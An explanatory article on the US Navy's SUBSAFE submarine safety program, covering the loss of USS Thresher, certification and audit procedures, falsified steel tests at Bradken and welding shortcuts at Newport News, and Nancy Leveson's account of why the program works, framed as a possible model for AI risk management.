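# SUBSAFE: the US Navy's submarine safety program as a model for AI safety

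## The loss of USS Thresher and the safety record since 1963

SUBSAFE is the United States Navy's program for certifying that a submarine will stay watertight and can get back to the surface if water comes in. The Navy created it in 1963, after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank with all 129 people aboard, and has not lost a certified submarine at sea since. People who work on the risks of advanced AI cite the program because a large organisation, under pressure to deliver a complicated and dangerous machine, seems to have ended one kind of catastrophe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers it a model, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes from her the principle that checking a system's parts one at a time cannot show that the system is safe.

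### The accident of 10 April 1963

Thresher was the first of a new class of attack submarine. It could dive to about 1,300 feet, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, while other postwar American submarines were limited to 700 feet. In April 1963 it left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard after nine months of repairs that the yard had expected to finish in six. On the morning of April 10, about 200 miles off the New England coast and with the rescue ship Skylark above, the crew began a test dive to full depth.

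Nobody survived, so the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) reconstructs what happened next from underwater telephone messages, distant sound recordings and computer runs. In the version the court thought most probable, something in the engine room gave way at about 9:09 and left a hole between two and five inches across. The crew called for full speed with the bow up and began blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks to force the water out and lighten the ship. At about 9:11 the reactor's coolant pumps either stopped or dropped to slow speed. In this version the crew had ordered them slowed, and the engines kept driving the ship for at least another minute and a half. Then an electrical fault shut the reactor down, perhaps because salt water had reached the switchboards, which were protected against drips but not fully against spray from below. The crew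 thereby lost their best way to surface, because a nuclear submarine in trouble at depth rises mainly by driving itself upward.

The compressed air system for emptying the ballast tanks failed too. Compressed air cools sharply as it expands, and moisture in it froze on strainers inside the valves. When the court ordered a long blow of the tanks on Thresher's sister ship Tinosa, ice blocked the strainers in about thirty seconds. At 9:13 Thresher told Skylark it was "experiencing minor difficulties" and trying to blow its tanks, and at 9:18 its hull collapsed.

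Even with everything working, the margin was thin. By the court's figures, a two-inch hole at 700 feet lets in 7.9 tons of water a minute, and a four-inch hole lets in 31.7 tons. The drain pump and the ballast air together could remove roughly 13.5 tons a minute. Thresher was nearly twice that deep. The crew also could not count on stopping a leak quickly, since they had needed twenty minutes to isolate a simulated one in a drill at the pier shortly before sailing.

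The loss of Thresher is usually blamed on the failure of a silver-brazed joint, in which a melted silver alloy seals two pipes together. The court of inquiry put a faulty joint of this kind first on a list of six possible sources of flooding, which also included undiscovered damage from explosive shock tests, a burst flexible hose and unknown causes. It warned that conjecture could come to be accepted as fact. Forty years later, Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the exact cause remained unknown. He was speaking for Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the headquarters that sets SUBSAFE's requirements. The account he then gave still included the failure of one or more brazed joints, which was by then the standard explanation.

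### Whether the flooding came first

Bruce Rule, who analysed the sound recordings for the Navy in 1963 and testified to the court, believes the electrical failure came first. In NavSource's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, a letter from about fifty years after the sinking, Rule describes a power supply whose frequency wavered for two minutes and then failed at 9:11, shutting down the coolant pumps and the reactor. In his account, ice kept the ballast blow from working, and the submarine sank unflooded to about 2,400 feet before the sea crushed it. His main evidence is that the Navy's listening system recorded no sound of flooding from Thresher. When the court turned a jet of water at test-depth pressure on electronic equipment in a dry dock, it recorded tremendous force, spray, fog and noise. A crew facing such a jet would hardly have reported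 minor difficulties, as Thresher's did.

The U.S. Navy began publishing the inquiry's papers in September 2020, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. A volunteer research team reviewed them for the U.S. Naval Institute and judged major flooding unlikely. The team thinks that smaller leaks, and a failure to pump out water during the descent, had left the submarine about 20,000 pounds too heavy at 1,300 feet to hold its depth once propulsion failed. It also notes that the court reported a year before searchers found and photographed the wreck. But the chart that Rule showed the court is missing from the release. The Navy supplied a different chart from the same array that points in the wrong direction, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis that is the main evidence against flooding.

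The dispute depends largely on why the crew first tried to blow the ballast tanks, more than a minute before the pumps stopped or slowed. The court interpreted the attempt as a response to flooding, while Rule infers that the submarine had already lost the use of its engines. The surviving evidence is consistent with both explanations. The Independent quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the service stands by the court's conclusions.

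In both accounts, the submarine ended up too heavy, without power, and with frozen air lines. The joints were dangerous whether or not one of them sank Thresher. In 1960 a five-inch joint on USS Barbel failed at about 650 feet, one of several accidents in which the court said the Navy had nearly lost a submarine.

### What the yard knew about the joints

In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships, the Navy headquarters then in charge of submarine construction, told the Portsmouth yard to keep at least one team testing Thresher's old joints with ultrasound throughout the overhaul. By 29 November the team had tested 145 joints and rejected 20 (13.8%). At that rate, about 400 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 such joints would have failed the test.

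If the 145 tested joints were a random sample, the standard error of that estimate would be √(0.14 × 0.86 / 145), or about 2.9 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range from 8.2% to 19.8%, or roughly 250 to 590 bad joints. But the sample was not random, because the team tested the joints that were easy to reach and had no insulation over them, and the yard then chose not to strip the insulation from the rest. Tests on two other submarines, Sculpin and Skipjack, had rejected about 22% of joints, which would mean about 660 bad joints on Thresher. A rejected joint had less bonded area than the standard required, generally 40%, and might still have held for years, but a single failure in a bad place could sink the submarine.

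The submarine sailed anyway, for understandable reasons. In a historical account, the U.S. Navy describes the ultrasonic method as experimental and poorly understood, and says the rules required no repair if a joint passed a visual inspection and the system passed its test. More testing also meant more delay. According to the research team's second article for the U.S. Naval Institute, many senior officers believed that a joint was sound if it had survived some forty trips to test depth, the shock tests and a pressure test. But forty safe dives don't prove that a joint is sound. If each dive carried a 7% chance of a joint failure, a submarine would still complete forty without one about one time in twenty. Joints on Barbel and other submarines had also failed after passing their pressure tests.

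The bad news also never reached the Bureau of Ships or anyone above Thresher's commanding officer in the operational chain. The yard's commander knew the results and the decision to test no further. Thresher's commanding officer got a copy of the decision, then handed the ship to a successor in January. The court's president asked Captain John Guerry, a yard officer who received weekly reports on the testing, whether Skipjack's failure rate had worried the yard's management before Thresher's overhaul. Guerry answered, "Admiral, I don't believe it did."

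The U.S. Navy court examined the organisation as well as the joints. In four years the annual shipbuilding program had grown from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while the Bureau's civilian staff ceiling had fallen from 3,800 to 3,100. The number of engineering officers had dropped by a fifth. Portsmouth was treating some specifications as goals instead of requirements, and the Bureau audited too little to catch it. Much of Thresher's technical handbook repeated, nearly word for word, the handbook for an older class with different systems. The commanding officer, the executive officer and both yard superintendents for the ship had changed during the overhaul. No organisation in the Navy had submarine safety as its sole responsibility. The court blamed no individual for these problems.

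### A program with two goals

The Navy created SUBSAFE on 3 June 1963, two days before the court of inquiry's hearings closed, and the Bureau of Ships issued the certification criterion by letter on 20 December. Sullivan traces the program's history to the inquiries and the Bureau's letter, and gives no part in it to Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. This casts some doubt on the familiar story that Rickover ordered his staff to design SUBSAFE.

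SUBSAFE aims to keep the sea out of the submarine and to ensure that the crew can recover if it gets in. The standard is "maximum reasonable assurance", meaning as much confidence as the Navy can reasonably have without claiming zero risk, and the Navy grants certification only on recorded evidence that others can verify. Fire, weapons and the reactor belong to other programs. Sullivan presented this narrow scope as a strength because it keeps the program focused, but it also limits what the program can prevent. If Rule is right about Thresher, the electrical system failed first and the reactor second, and SUBSAFE would have helped mainly at the last stage, by providing a working ballast system. The Navy has since fitted such a system, with a shorter and less obstructed path for the air.

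### What the record can prove

Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, and no loss has been reported since, as of December 2026. This record counts only submarines lost at sea. It excludes USS Miami, which never sailed again after a shipyard worker set it on fire in 2012; SUBSAFE does not cover fires.

The record since 1963 is usually compared with the years from 1915 to 1963, when the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. (Another count gives fifteen, with Thresher as the last. Sullivan names no boats for the earlier period, so the extra one is hard to identify, but it barely changes the rate.) At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 more in the 63 years since, and the gap between that figure and the actual record is too large to put down to luck.

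But that baseline is generous. Seven of the fifteen boats on the shorter list sank before 1930, and four more sank between 1941 and 1944. From 1946 to 1963 there were three losses: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958, and Thresher. At that rate, the Navy would lose about 10 boats in 63 years. Cochino sank after a battery fire and explosions, and Stickleback after a collision with a destroyer escort. Of the three, only Thresher's loss began with the kind of material failure that SUBSAFE exists to prevent, and that assumes the court was right about the flooding.

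A rate of one loss in eighteen years implies an expected 3.5 losses in 63 years, with about a one in thirty chance of none. This is weaker evidence for the program than it appears, because the rate comes from a single sinking, the one that prompted the program. A single event is compatible with a true rate five times higher or forty times lower. A before-and-after count of serious flooding incidents would be a far better test than a count of sinkings. The court listed such incidents on eight submarines, including Thresher, which provides a start on the "before" count.

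The fleet has also become smaller since the 1960s, and the submarines are better designed. Some of the most useful lessons from Thresher concerned operation rather than certification. According to research published by the U.S. Naval Institute, coolant pumps running at slow speed could have kept going on battery power, and a procedure already existed for using leftover reactor heat to drive a submarine to the surface after a shutdown. The Navy approved that procedure for general use only after the accident. SUBSAFE very likely deserves a good part of the credit for the safety record, but we can't tell how much from the number of sinkings.

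USS Scorpion, lost in May 1968 with 99 men, had no SUBSAFE certificate because the Navy had put off the required work to shorten an overhaul. The most likely cause is the explosion of one of its own torpedoes, though NavSource carries Rule's competing view, based on a 1970 report by a Navy technical group, that hydrogen gas caused the loss. Either way the cause lies outside the program, and Sullivan himself said that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated it. The loss is therefore not evidence for or against SUBSAFE, even though Scorpion was uncertified and the certified submarines survived.

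The USS San Francisco accident is better evidence. In January 2005 this certified submarine ran into an undersea mountain near Guam at high speed. The collision killed one sailor, injured dozens and tore open ballast tanks at the bow, but the pressure hull held, and the crew surfaced and brought the ship home. The collision was a failure of navigation, which SUBSAFE is not meant to prevent, but its aftermath tested both of the program's goals under conditions that no sea trial would attempt. This is only one case, and there is no identical collision involving an uncertified submarine to compare it with, so some of the credit may belong to a strong hull that the Navy would have built anyway.

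## Certifying a submarine and keeping it certified

Before a new submarine goes to sea, the Navy wants signed proof of how people designed, made, installed and tested the parts that keep the water out or bring the boat back to the surface. Navy officials described the procedure below in 2002 and 2003, and some office names have changed since.

### What falls inside the boundary

The SUBSAFE boundary includes the pressure hull (the strong inner hull that withstands the pressure of the sea) and its supporting structure, every system that carries seawater or is open to it, and the systems a crew would need to recover from flooding. Engineers mark the boundary on drawings and in a "boundary book", so a pipefitter can look up whether a particular valve is inside it.

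The Navy keeps the boundary small because the rules inside it are expensive. NASA (2002) studied the program and found that inside the boundary, the Navy tells contractors both what to achieve and how to do it. Contractors can choose their own methods only outside the SUBSAFE and reactor boundaries. Program managers, who answer for cost and schedule, can't relax a SUBSAFE requirement on their own. If the Navy applied the same rules to the galley and the bunks, inspectors would have less time for the hull, and managers would have good reasons to press for exceptions.

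Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had redrawn the line as recovery systems improved and as yards got better at identifying and tracking materials. Software has been a harder case. The Virginia class is the first that the crew steers and dives mainly through computers, so a programming error could affect their ability to recover from flooding. A Navy team wrote ten rules for such software, under one overarching rule that it must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. In 2002 NASA described the Navy's approach as conservative and still evolving.

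### No evidence, no certificate

Objective quality evidence (OQE) is any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, in numbers or words, based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. For a weld, this could be an X-ray but not the welder's reputation. Without OQE there is no basis for certification, Sullivan said, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done."

If a yard loses the record of a sound weld, it has to produce new evidence, perhaps by inspecting the joint again or by cutting it out and starting over, even though the joint is as strong as before. The Navy accepts this extra work because nobody can tell a good undocumented joint from a bad one by looking at it, and because investigators found that records of the work on Thresher were incomplete or missing.

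OQE shows only that people took deliberate steps to meet the requirements. The part could still fail if the requirements were wrong or the records are false.

### One valve, from the foundry to sea trials

SUBSAFE certification covers design, material, fabrication and testing. Take a valve that shuts off a seawater pipe where the pipe passes through the hull.

Engineers first draw the valve, the pipe and the joint between them, and the independent technical authority or its formal delegate approves the drawings. The approved drawings, the system diagram and the boundary book must then stay up to date for as long as the submarine is in service.

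Certifying material begins with the purchase contract, which must state the technical requirements. The foundry that casts a valve records the chemistry of the melt, the heat treatment and the results of strength tests. When the valve arrives at the yard, inspectors check it against those records, and for critical material they may also analyse the metal themselves. Workers then mark the valve and keep it in controlled storage. Just before installation, the installer can look up the marking in a Navy database as a last check that the metal is certified.

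For fabrication, the yard has to qualify the welding procedure before using it on the submarine, and the welder has to train in that procedure and pass a formal qualification. The yard also calibrates its gauges, torque wrenches and temperature sensors. The welder then makes the joint and signs a record certifying that it met the requirements. An inspector examines the weld without damaging it, for instance with X-rays or magnetic particles, and fills in a separate form. If the valve has parts that bolt together, the mechanic completes an assembly record.

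Testing starts with individual components, then moves to systems and the whole ship. For a valve, the yard puts the valve and its piping under water pressure, checks that the valve opens and closes, and records the data on test forms with the names of the people who ran and witnessed the test. From the first inspection before testing, the valve is under re-entry control, the Navy's procedure for any later work on it, so nobody can loosen a bolt unnoticed after the valve has passed.

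All this produces a lot of paperwork, and both the organisations that did the work and the Navy office that supervises them must also issue formal statements of compliance. Auditors then examine a sample. For a few critical components, they trace the entire paper trail, which the Navy calls a vertical audit. NASA gives examples of the questions they ask: who installed the part, who inspected it, where their training records are, where the metal came from, and where to find the toughness results for that batch.

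The final headquarters audit of a new submarine usually comes four to six weeks before the "fast cruise", in which the crew runs the boat at the pier with no outside contact. The yard must first resolve the serious findings. The program manager works through a checklist of required documents, has the technical authority and the SUBSAFE office review them, and presents the package to an admiral, the Program Executive Officer for Submarines. After a major overhaul, the package goes to a different admiral, the Deputy Commander for Undersea Warfare.

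The admiral's first approval covers sea trials only. During the trials, the crew takes the submarine through its range of speeds, angles and depths in small steps. The yard fixes what goes wrong, and a second review follows before the Navy authorises unrestricted operations. The period from fast cruise to delivery usually lasts about three months, at the end of about five years of construction.

### Re-entry control and periodic inspections

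A certificate describes a submarine on a particular day. Seals wear, pipes corrode, and mechanics take things apart to mend them.

Suppose the valve starts to leak some years later. To open it, the yard has to start a re-entry control document, which maintains work discipline by setting out the job and the standards it must meet. The document also makes people personally accountable, because those who authorise, perform and certify the work and testing all sign their names. Finally, it collects the OQE that the Navy needs to keep the certificate valid. An independent reviewer checks that the paperwork is complete before anyone closes the document. If the maintenance period is longer than six months, headquarters must also do a new audit. For shorter periods, the yard's own quality staff and the fleet command do the auditing.

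Re-entry control deals with parts that someone has disturbed, but untouched parts can also deteriorate, so the Navy requires periodic inspections and tests. Its Unrestricted Operation/Maintenance Requirement Cards specify where, when and how to inspect each item, and what result is acceptable. The system began in 1969 as a way to extend the operating cycle of one submarine, USS Queenfish, by a year, and it is now the technical basis for letting any submarine keep diving to its full test depth. The crew can do some of the inspections, but others require a shipyard.

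If a submarine misses its inspections, the Navy can forbid it to dive unless NAVSEA approves a waiver. Waivers for submarines in service can come with conditions, such as a shallower depth limit, a lower speed, or a repair on return to port. The Navy rarely accepts waivers for new submarines.

### What the rule cost USS Boise

The attack submarine USS Boise was due for an overhaul in fiscal year 2016, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Navy to inactivate USS Boise after prolonged repair delays*. It waited at the pier, and in 2017 it lost its permission to dive. Army Recognition's *US Navy drops USS Boise as overhaul delivers 3 missions versus 15* (2026) identifies this as the loss of its SUBSAFE certification. Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia began a $1.2 billion overhaul in 2024, according to Military Times' *US Navy ends USS Boise submarine overhaul after price tag soars*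 (2026).

On 10 April 2026, 63 years to the day after Thresher sank, the Navy announced that it would retire Boise with the work unfinished. It explained in *Navy announces inactivation of USS Boise (SSN 764)* (U.S. Navy, 2026) that the skilled workers were needed more on new submarines and the rest of the fleet. Talcott (2026), in *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up*, cited Navy Secretary John Phelan as saying that almost $800 million had been spent and 22% of the work was done. At that rate the whole job would have cost about $3.6 billion. That estimate may be too high, since early spending often pays for planning and parts used later, but Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Calls It Quits On Attack Submarine USS Boise's Never Ending Overhaul*, also put the boat years and billions of dollars from returning to service.

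SUBSAFE did not cause the wait for a shipyard, but the rule prevented the Navy from hiding the delay by sending an overdue submarine to sea, as it had done with Scorpion. As a result, a warship could not dive for the last nine years of its career. A safety record that counts only sinkings omits this loss, which should be weighed against whatever the program saves.

### Why the Navy does not certify by probability

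A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely an accident is. Analysts list the events that could lead to it, estimate the probability of each, and combine the probabilities. If a seawater pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a given year, and the valve that should isolate it fails to close one time in 100, the chance of uncontrolled flooding through that pipe is 1 in 100,000 a year, provided the two failures are independent. SUBSAFE does not accept such figures as grounds for certification. When NASA studied the submarine program, it saw no significant use of the method.

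Civil nuclear regulators, by contrast, came to use risk assessment more, and they had good reasons. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated the probabilities of many accidents at two nuclear plants. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, but the study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a leak through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. A list of mandatory requirements doesn't show which combinations of small failures like these matter most. Since 1995 the Commission's policy has been to use risk assessment more widely, as a complement to its fixed engineering requirements.

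The reasoning behind SUBSAFE is that nobody can usually verify a risk estimate. An inspector can compare a weld record with the weld. But suppose an analyst estimates that a submarine has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost to flooding in each year of service. To confirm this from experience with 95% confidence, the Navy would need about 30,000 submarine-years without a loss (–ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and 3 ÷ 1/10,000 = 30,000). With around 70 submarines, that would take more than 400 years.

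Engineers can test the smaller numbers that go into the estimate, such as how often a valve sticks, but errors can arise when they combine them. If the pipe and the valve came from the same bad batch of metal, they may fail together. In the example above, a shared flaw that disables both once in 10,000 years would make flooding eleven times as likely as originally estimated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, it announced that it no longer considered the Reactor Safety Study's figure for overall risk reliable. The study's findings about which accidents to worry about proved much more reliable.

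So the Navy is right not to accept a low estimated probability of failure in place of a missing test. This is a weaker argument against using probabilities to decide where to look for problems, and the submarine program already does some of that. NASA found that Electric Boat, one of the two American submarine builders, used fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) and reliability predictions in its design work. Maintenance planners were also using decades of failure data to relax inspection schedules from the late 1960s that had proved too cautious.

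### The falsified steel tests at Bradken

The preference for evidence over estimates depends on the evidence being true, but for 32 years much of the evidence about one supplier's submarine steel was false.

Bradken was the Navy's leading supplier of the high-strength steel castings that shipbuilders used to make submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The falsification affected 30 submarines. It lasted from 1985 to 2017, according to Fox News, which cites Thomas's plea agreement. The tests measured whether the steel was strong and tough enough to survive a collision or combat. The Associated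 Press (2020) reported that Thomas thought it was stupid to require some of them to be done at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit.

It came to light in May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested they were not the result of fraud. The company later admitted that this suggestion had hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Thomas went to prison for 30 months. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, to find out how dangerous the parts were, and it now monitors some of them in service. Prosecutors did not allege that any of the parts had failed.

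The Justice Department's announcements do not mention SUBSAFE, but the pressure hull is the core of the SUBSAFE boundary, so at least some of the castings were very likely inside that boundary. USS San Francisco's hull held in the 2005 collision, but the submarine was built before the falsification began, so its survival is no evidence that the steel in these castings would hold as well.

Every step of the certification procedure could have gone as planned and still missed the fraud. An auditor who asked for the toughness results on a Bradken casting would have received a card with a passing number. Inspectors at the receiving yard could confirm the alloy without harming the casting, but a toughness test breaks the sample, so the yard probably had to rely on the foundry's results. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Bradken, the government contended that the company's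 own controls also missed the misconduct from 2009 to 2017, when Thomas falsified results for at least 50 melts. A probabilistic risk assessment would have missed it too, because the analysts would have used the same false numbers.

Independent retesting would probably have caught the falsification quickly. Results were falsified for about half the batches, so an outside laboratory that tested samples from five batches chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one false result (1 – 0.5⁵). A few of those batches might have passed the retest, since toughness varies from sample to sample, so testing ten would have been safer. OQE is by definition evidence that can be verified, but it seems that nobody outside the laboratory verified these results for three decades.

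### The welds at Newport News

In September 2024 Newport News Shipbuilding admitted that some of its welders had knowingly bypassed welding procedures. The yard learned of this through internal reporting and saw no sign of malicious intent, according to Fabey's *HII acknowledges welding shortcuts on carriers and submarines as lawmakers investigate*. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that other shipbuilders at the yard had discovered the problem. At Bradken, too, someone close to the work noticed. Janes reported that an executive of HII, the yard's owner, later told investors that fewer than two dozen welders were involved. It is unclear how long they had been bypassing the procedures.

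The problem potentially affected 26 ships, including aircraft carriers. The carrier George Washington and the submarines Hyman G. Rickover and New Jersey were already in service. The Navy Secretary wrote to Congress that NAVSEA had found none of the welds in question on parts of these three ships that affect safety or operations, according to Defense News' *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (2024). That would put the welds outside the SUBSAFE boundary. Technical experts were still checking specific welds on the other 23 ships, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC leaders probe Navy on Newport News faulty welding problem* (2024).

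A welder who skips steps on a minor bracket may also skip them on a hull joint, and the joint may look fine afterwards. Investigators who find bad welds therefore have reason to check what else the same people welded, as well as which parts are affected. Every weld record inside the SUBSAFE boundary names the person who did the work, so once investigators know which welders broke the rules, they can find each critical joint those welders signed for and test it again.

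## Who can refuse, and how compliance is audited

A certification rule's strength depends on whether someone can enforce it when a submarine is late. The Navy gives that power to people who aren't responsible for the delivery date. It divides authority among the program manager, the independent technical authority and the independent safety and quality assurance authority, an arrangement it calls the separation of powers or, less formally, the three-legged stool.

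### One late submarine and a cheaper valve

Suppose a program manager is four months behind schedule, and a supplier offers a cheaper seawater valve that could arrive next week. The manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but can buy the valve only if the technical authority has already approved it for the job, and otherwise has to ask the authority for approval.

The request goes to a warrant holder, an engineer with formal authority from NAVSEA over one technical area. The warrant holder can refuse the valve, approve it as meeting the standard, or accept it as an exception after identifying the risks and discussing them with the manager's office and the safety office. The manager can argue but can't sign the exception.

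The safety authority runs the SUBSAFE program and audits everyone who works in it. Its engineers can challenge the manager over whether the yard installed the valve that the technical authority approved. They can also challenge the technical authority over whether the exception follows SUBSAFE's rules. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared the Navy's programs with NASA's after the 2003 space shuttle loss, found that a manager needed approval from both the technical and safety authorities to adapt a requirement.

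NAVSEA's head of ship design and engineering, a post Sullivan held in 2003, has the final word in disputes about technical requirements. Certifying that a submarine is ready, however, requires everyone's agreement, which the certifying admiral must confirm. Representatives of the other two authorities attend when the manager presents the certification package, and any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. Sullivan described no procedure for outvoting a holdout, so a deadlock keeps the submarine in port, and the delay mostly hurts the manager who wants to deliver it.

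The parties are not fully separate. After an overhaul, the admiral who certifies the submarine also heads the Undersea Warfare Directorate, which includes the safety office and the technical representative at the meeting, so someone who stops the process may be defying a superior.

This lends some support to Leveson's view that the structure works only because top management supports it. She writes that when program managers complain that the requirements will keep them from delivering submarines, the requirements prevail. The separation of powers restrains a manager under pressure, but it protects much less against the people at the top, as when the Chief of Naval Operations allowed Scorpion's safety work to be postponed.

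### Audits of ships and of organisations

People who don't know what is happening in the yard can't make much use of the power to refuse, so the Navy checks compliance at three levels. The shipyard or contractor inspects its own work, audits its own procedures and hands over the evidence. A local government office watches critical jobs, audits the contractor and certifies its work to headquarters. NAVSEA sets the requirements and conducts its own audits.

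A ship audit, such as the one before sea trials, covers the evidence for one submarine. In a functional audit, NAVSEA examines how an organisation works. Auditors review its procedures, watch jobs in progress and judge whether it can produce parts or designs that the Navy could certify. While a ship audit might find a missing weld record, a functional audit might find that the yard has no reliable way to notice missing records, a problem that affects every submarine it works on.

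A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from NAVSEA headquarters. The team must base each finding on a clear violation of a requirement or label it an "operational improvement". The auditors do not rate individuals or assign blame, and they expect the facility to help make the report accurate. People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, so this approach probably brings out information that a harsher audit would miss. It works less well against someone who is lying, like the laboratory director who falsified Bradken's steel tests.

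SUBSAFE auditors also start by assuming that the facility complies, and set out to confirm it. This seems to conflict with Leveson's more recent advice. *Designing an Effective SMS* (Leveson, 2025), a tutorial on safety management systems, tells assessors to look for evidence that a design is unsafe instead of building an argument that it is safe. Auditors who expect to confirm compliance may stop looking for problems too early.

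### The reform of 1986

For its first two decades, SUBSAFE audited only ships. In 1984 NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole program, and in September 1985 it set up the safety and quality assurance office as an independent organisation. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and incidents and breakdowns in critical components raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of senior reviewers, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency.

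Sullivan told Congress that the reviews found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals, as they had at Portsmouth before the loss of Thresher. Program officials had also assumed that a second audit of a ship would find nothing.

From then on, the Navy audited every level of the program every two years, including the most senior managers. People from the shipyards now examine NAVSEA headquarters, which has to correct the problems they find. The officials also concluded that the people who verify compliance must have the same standing as the program managers and the technical authority.

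These dates make SUBSAFE's record harder to explain. The safety office became independent only when the program was 22 years old, and nobody audited headquarters until a year later. Yet the Navy lost no certified submarine before these changes either. Perhaps the early record was mostly due to the original rules on materials and testing. It could also have been luck. At the 1946–1963 rate of one relevant loss in eighteen years, the Navy would have about a 30% chance of going 22 years without one.

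### Reporting problems and remembering Thresher

Some problems, such as a cracked pipe, can't wait for an audit that happens every two years. People who find a significant problem with SUBSAFE compliance, such as defective material or a procedure that doesn't work, must send NAVSEA a first report within 24 hours. It describes what happened, the apparent causes and what they have done so far. Trouble reports on significant problems go to every organisation with SUBSAFE responsibilities, and the SUBSAFE directors of those organisations meet twice a year to discuss common problems.

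If a 24-hour reporting rule had existed in 1962, the Bureau of Ships would probably have heard about Thresher's rejected joints almost at once, but someone there would still have had to decide to hold the ship.

Everyone who works on SUBSAFE at headquarters, from apprentices to admirals, attends training once a year, and contractors hold refresher sessions. According to Sullivan, they watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. Instructors then go through recent defects. SUBSAFE's leaders name ignorance, arrogance and complacency as their biggest challenges, and complacency gets harder to fight as fewer people remember the accident.

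The evidence that this training works is mostly anecdotal. Rear Admiral Walt Cantrell recalled taking sceptical visitors from NASA aboard a submarine, where they picked a sailor at random and asked about SUBSAFE. The sailor, a machinist's mate, described it completely and correctly.

### Whether colleagues can audit each other

SUBSAFE auditors might go easy on each other, because someone who audits one year may be audited the next, and both sides belong to what SUBSAFE's training material calls a "very special family". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had a similar concern about quality inspectors at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, who worked inside the organisation they were checking and could become too familiar with it.

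SUBSAFE uses peers as auditors because they know where to look. A welding engineer from another yard can spot a bad practice that a professional auditor would miss, and can bring good practices back to their own yard. The visitors also aren't responsible for the schedule of the submarine they are auditing. The headquarters safety office has equal standing with the program manager.

This protects well against schedule pressure but less well against shared beliefs. Before Thresher sank, many senior officers thought a joint that had survived forty deep dives must be sound. Thirty auditors from the same community would probably have agreed. A few outsiders on each team would help. The Navy seems to have seen some value in this, since in 2003 it was completing an agreement with NASA for each to take part in the other's functional audits.

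### Leveson's explanation

Leveson explains SUBSAFE's success with an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers usually picture an accident as a chain of failures, such as a joint breaking, water coming in and the power failing, and try to prevent it by strengthening a link. But some accidents happen even though every part works. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded during the descent, the software took the signal for a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but their designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

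STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start with constraints, such as "the engines must run until the spacecraft reaches the ground". They work out who or what enforces each constraint, from software up to managers and legislators, and what information each of these controllers needs. Then they look for ways a controller's picture of the situation could become inaccurate. They also consider how the controls might weaken over time, since organisations under cost pressure tend to cut precautions that seem unnecessary, as effective precautions often do.

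Thresher fits this model well. The Bureau of Ships was responsible for the quality of the joints but lacked the test results that would have corrected its beliefs about them. Under SUBSAFE, NAVSEA gets such information from signed evidence, audits and trouble reports, and can act on it by withholding a certificate. Repeated inspections and training work against decay.

SUBSAFE's fit with STAMP proves less than it seems to. Leveson published STAMP in 2004, four decades after the Navy designed SUBSAFE, and the theory is broad enough to fit most well-run programs. Much of SUBSAFE also consists of taking care over parts, through certified metal, qualified welders and pressure tests. An engineer who saw accidents only as chains of failures would have recommended those too.

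Most of the success factors on Leveson's list are organisational. Leaders back the program, refuse to compromise its requirements and submit to audits themselves. The requirements are clear and written down, so the program doesn't depend on a forceful personality. Workers learn why the rules exist, and certification continues for the life of the ship. The list also includes the separation of powers, objective quality evidence and audits in which the audited facility takes part.

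Leveson thinks that most of these factors would transfer to private industry. Her best argument is that private contractors already do much of the work in a program of about 40,000 people, and they meet the requirements. But these contractors have a customer that pays for the extra work and won't accept a submarine without it. Companies that sell to the public seldom have such a customer. Leveson acknowledges that an organisation's basic goals are the main difference.

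She, Dulac and colleagues criticise researchers who drew general lessons about safety from aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where safety is often the main goal and people understand the technology well. They write that in peacetime the Navy can keep a nuclear submarine in port until it meets its safety goals, whereas NASA often can't wait. The same objection applies to drawing lessons from SUBSAFE.

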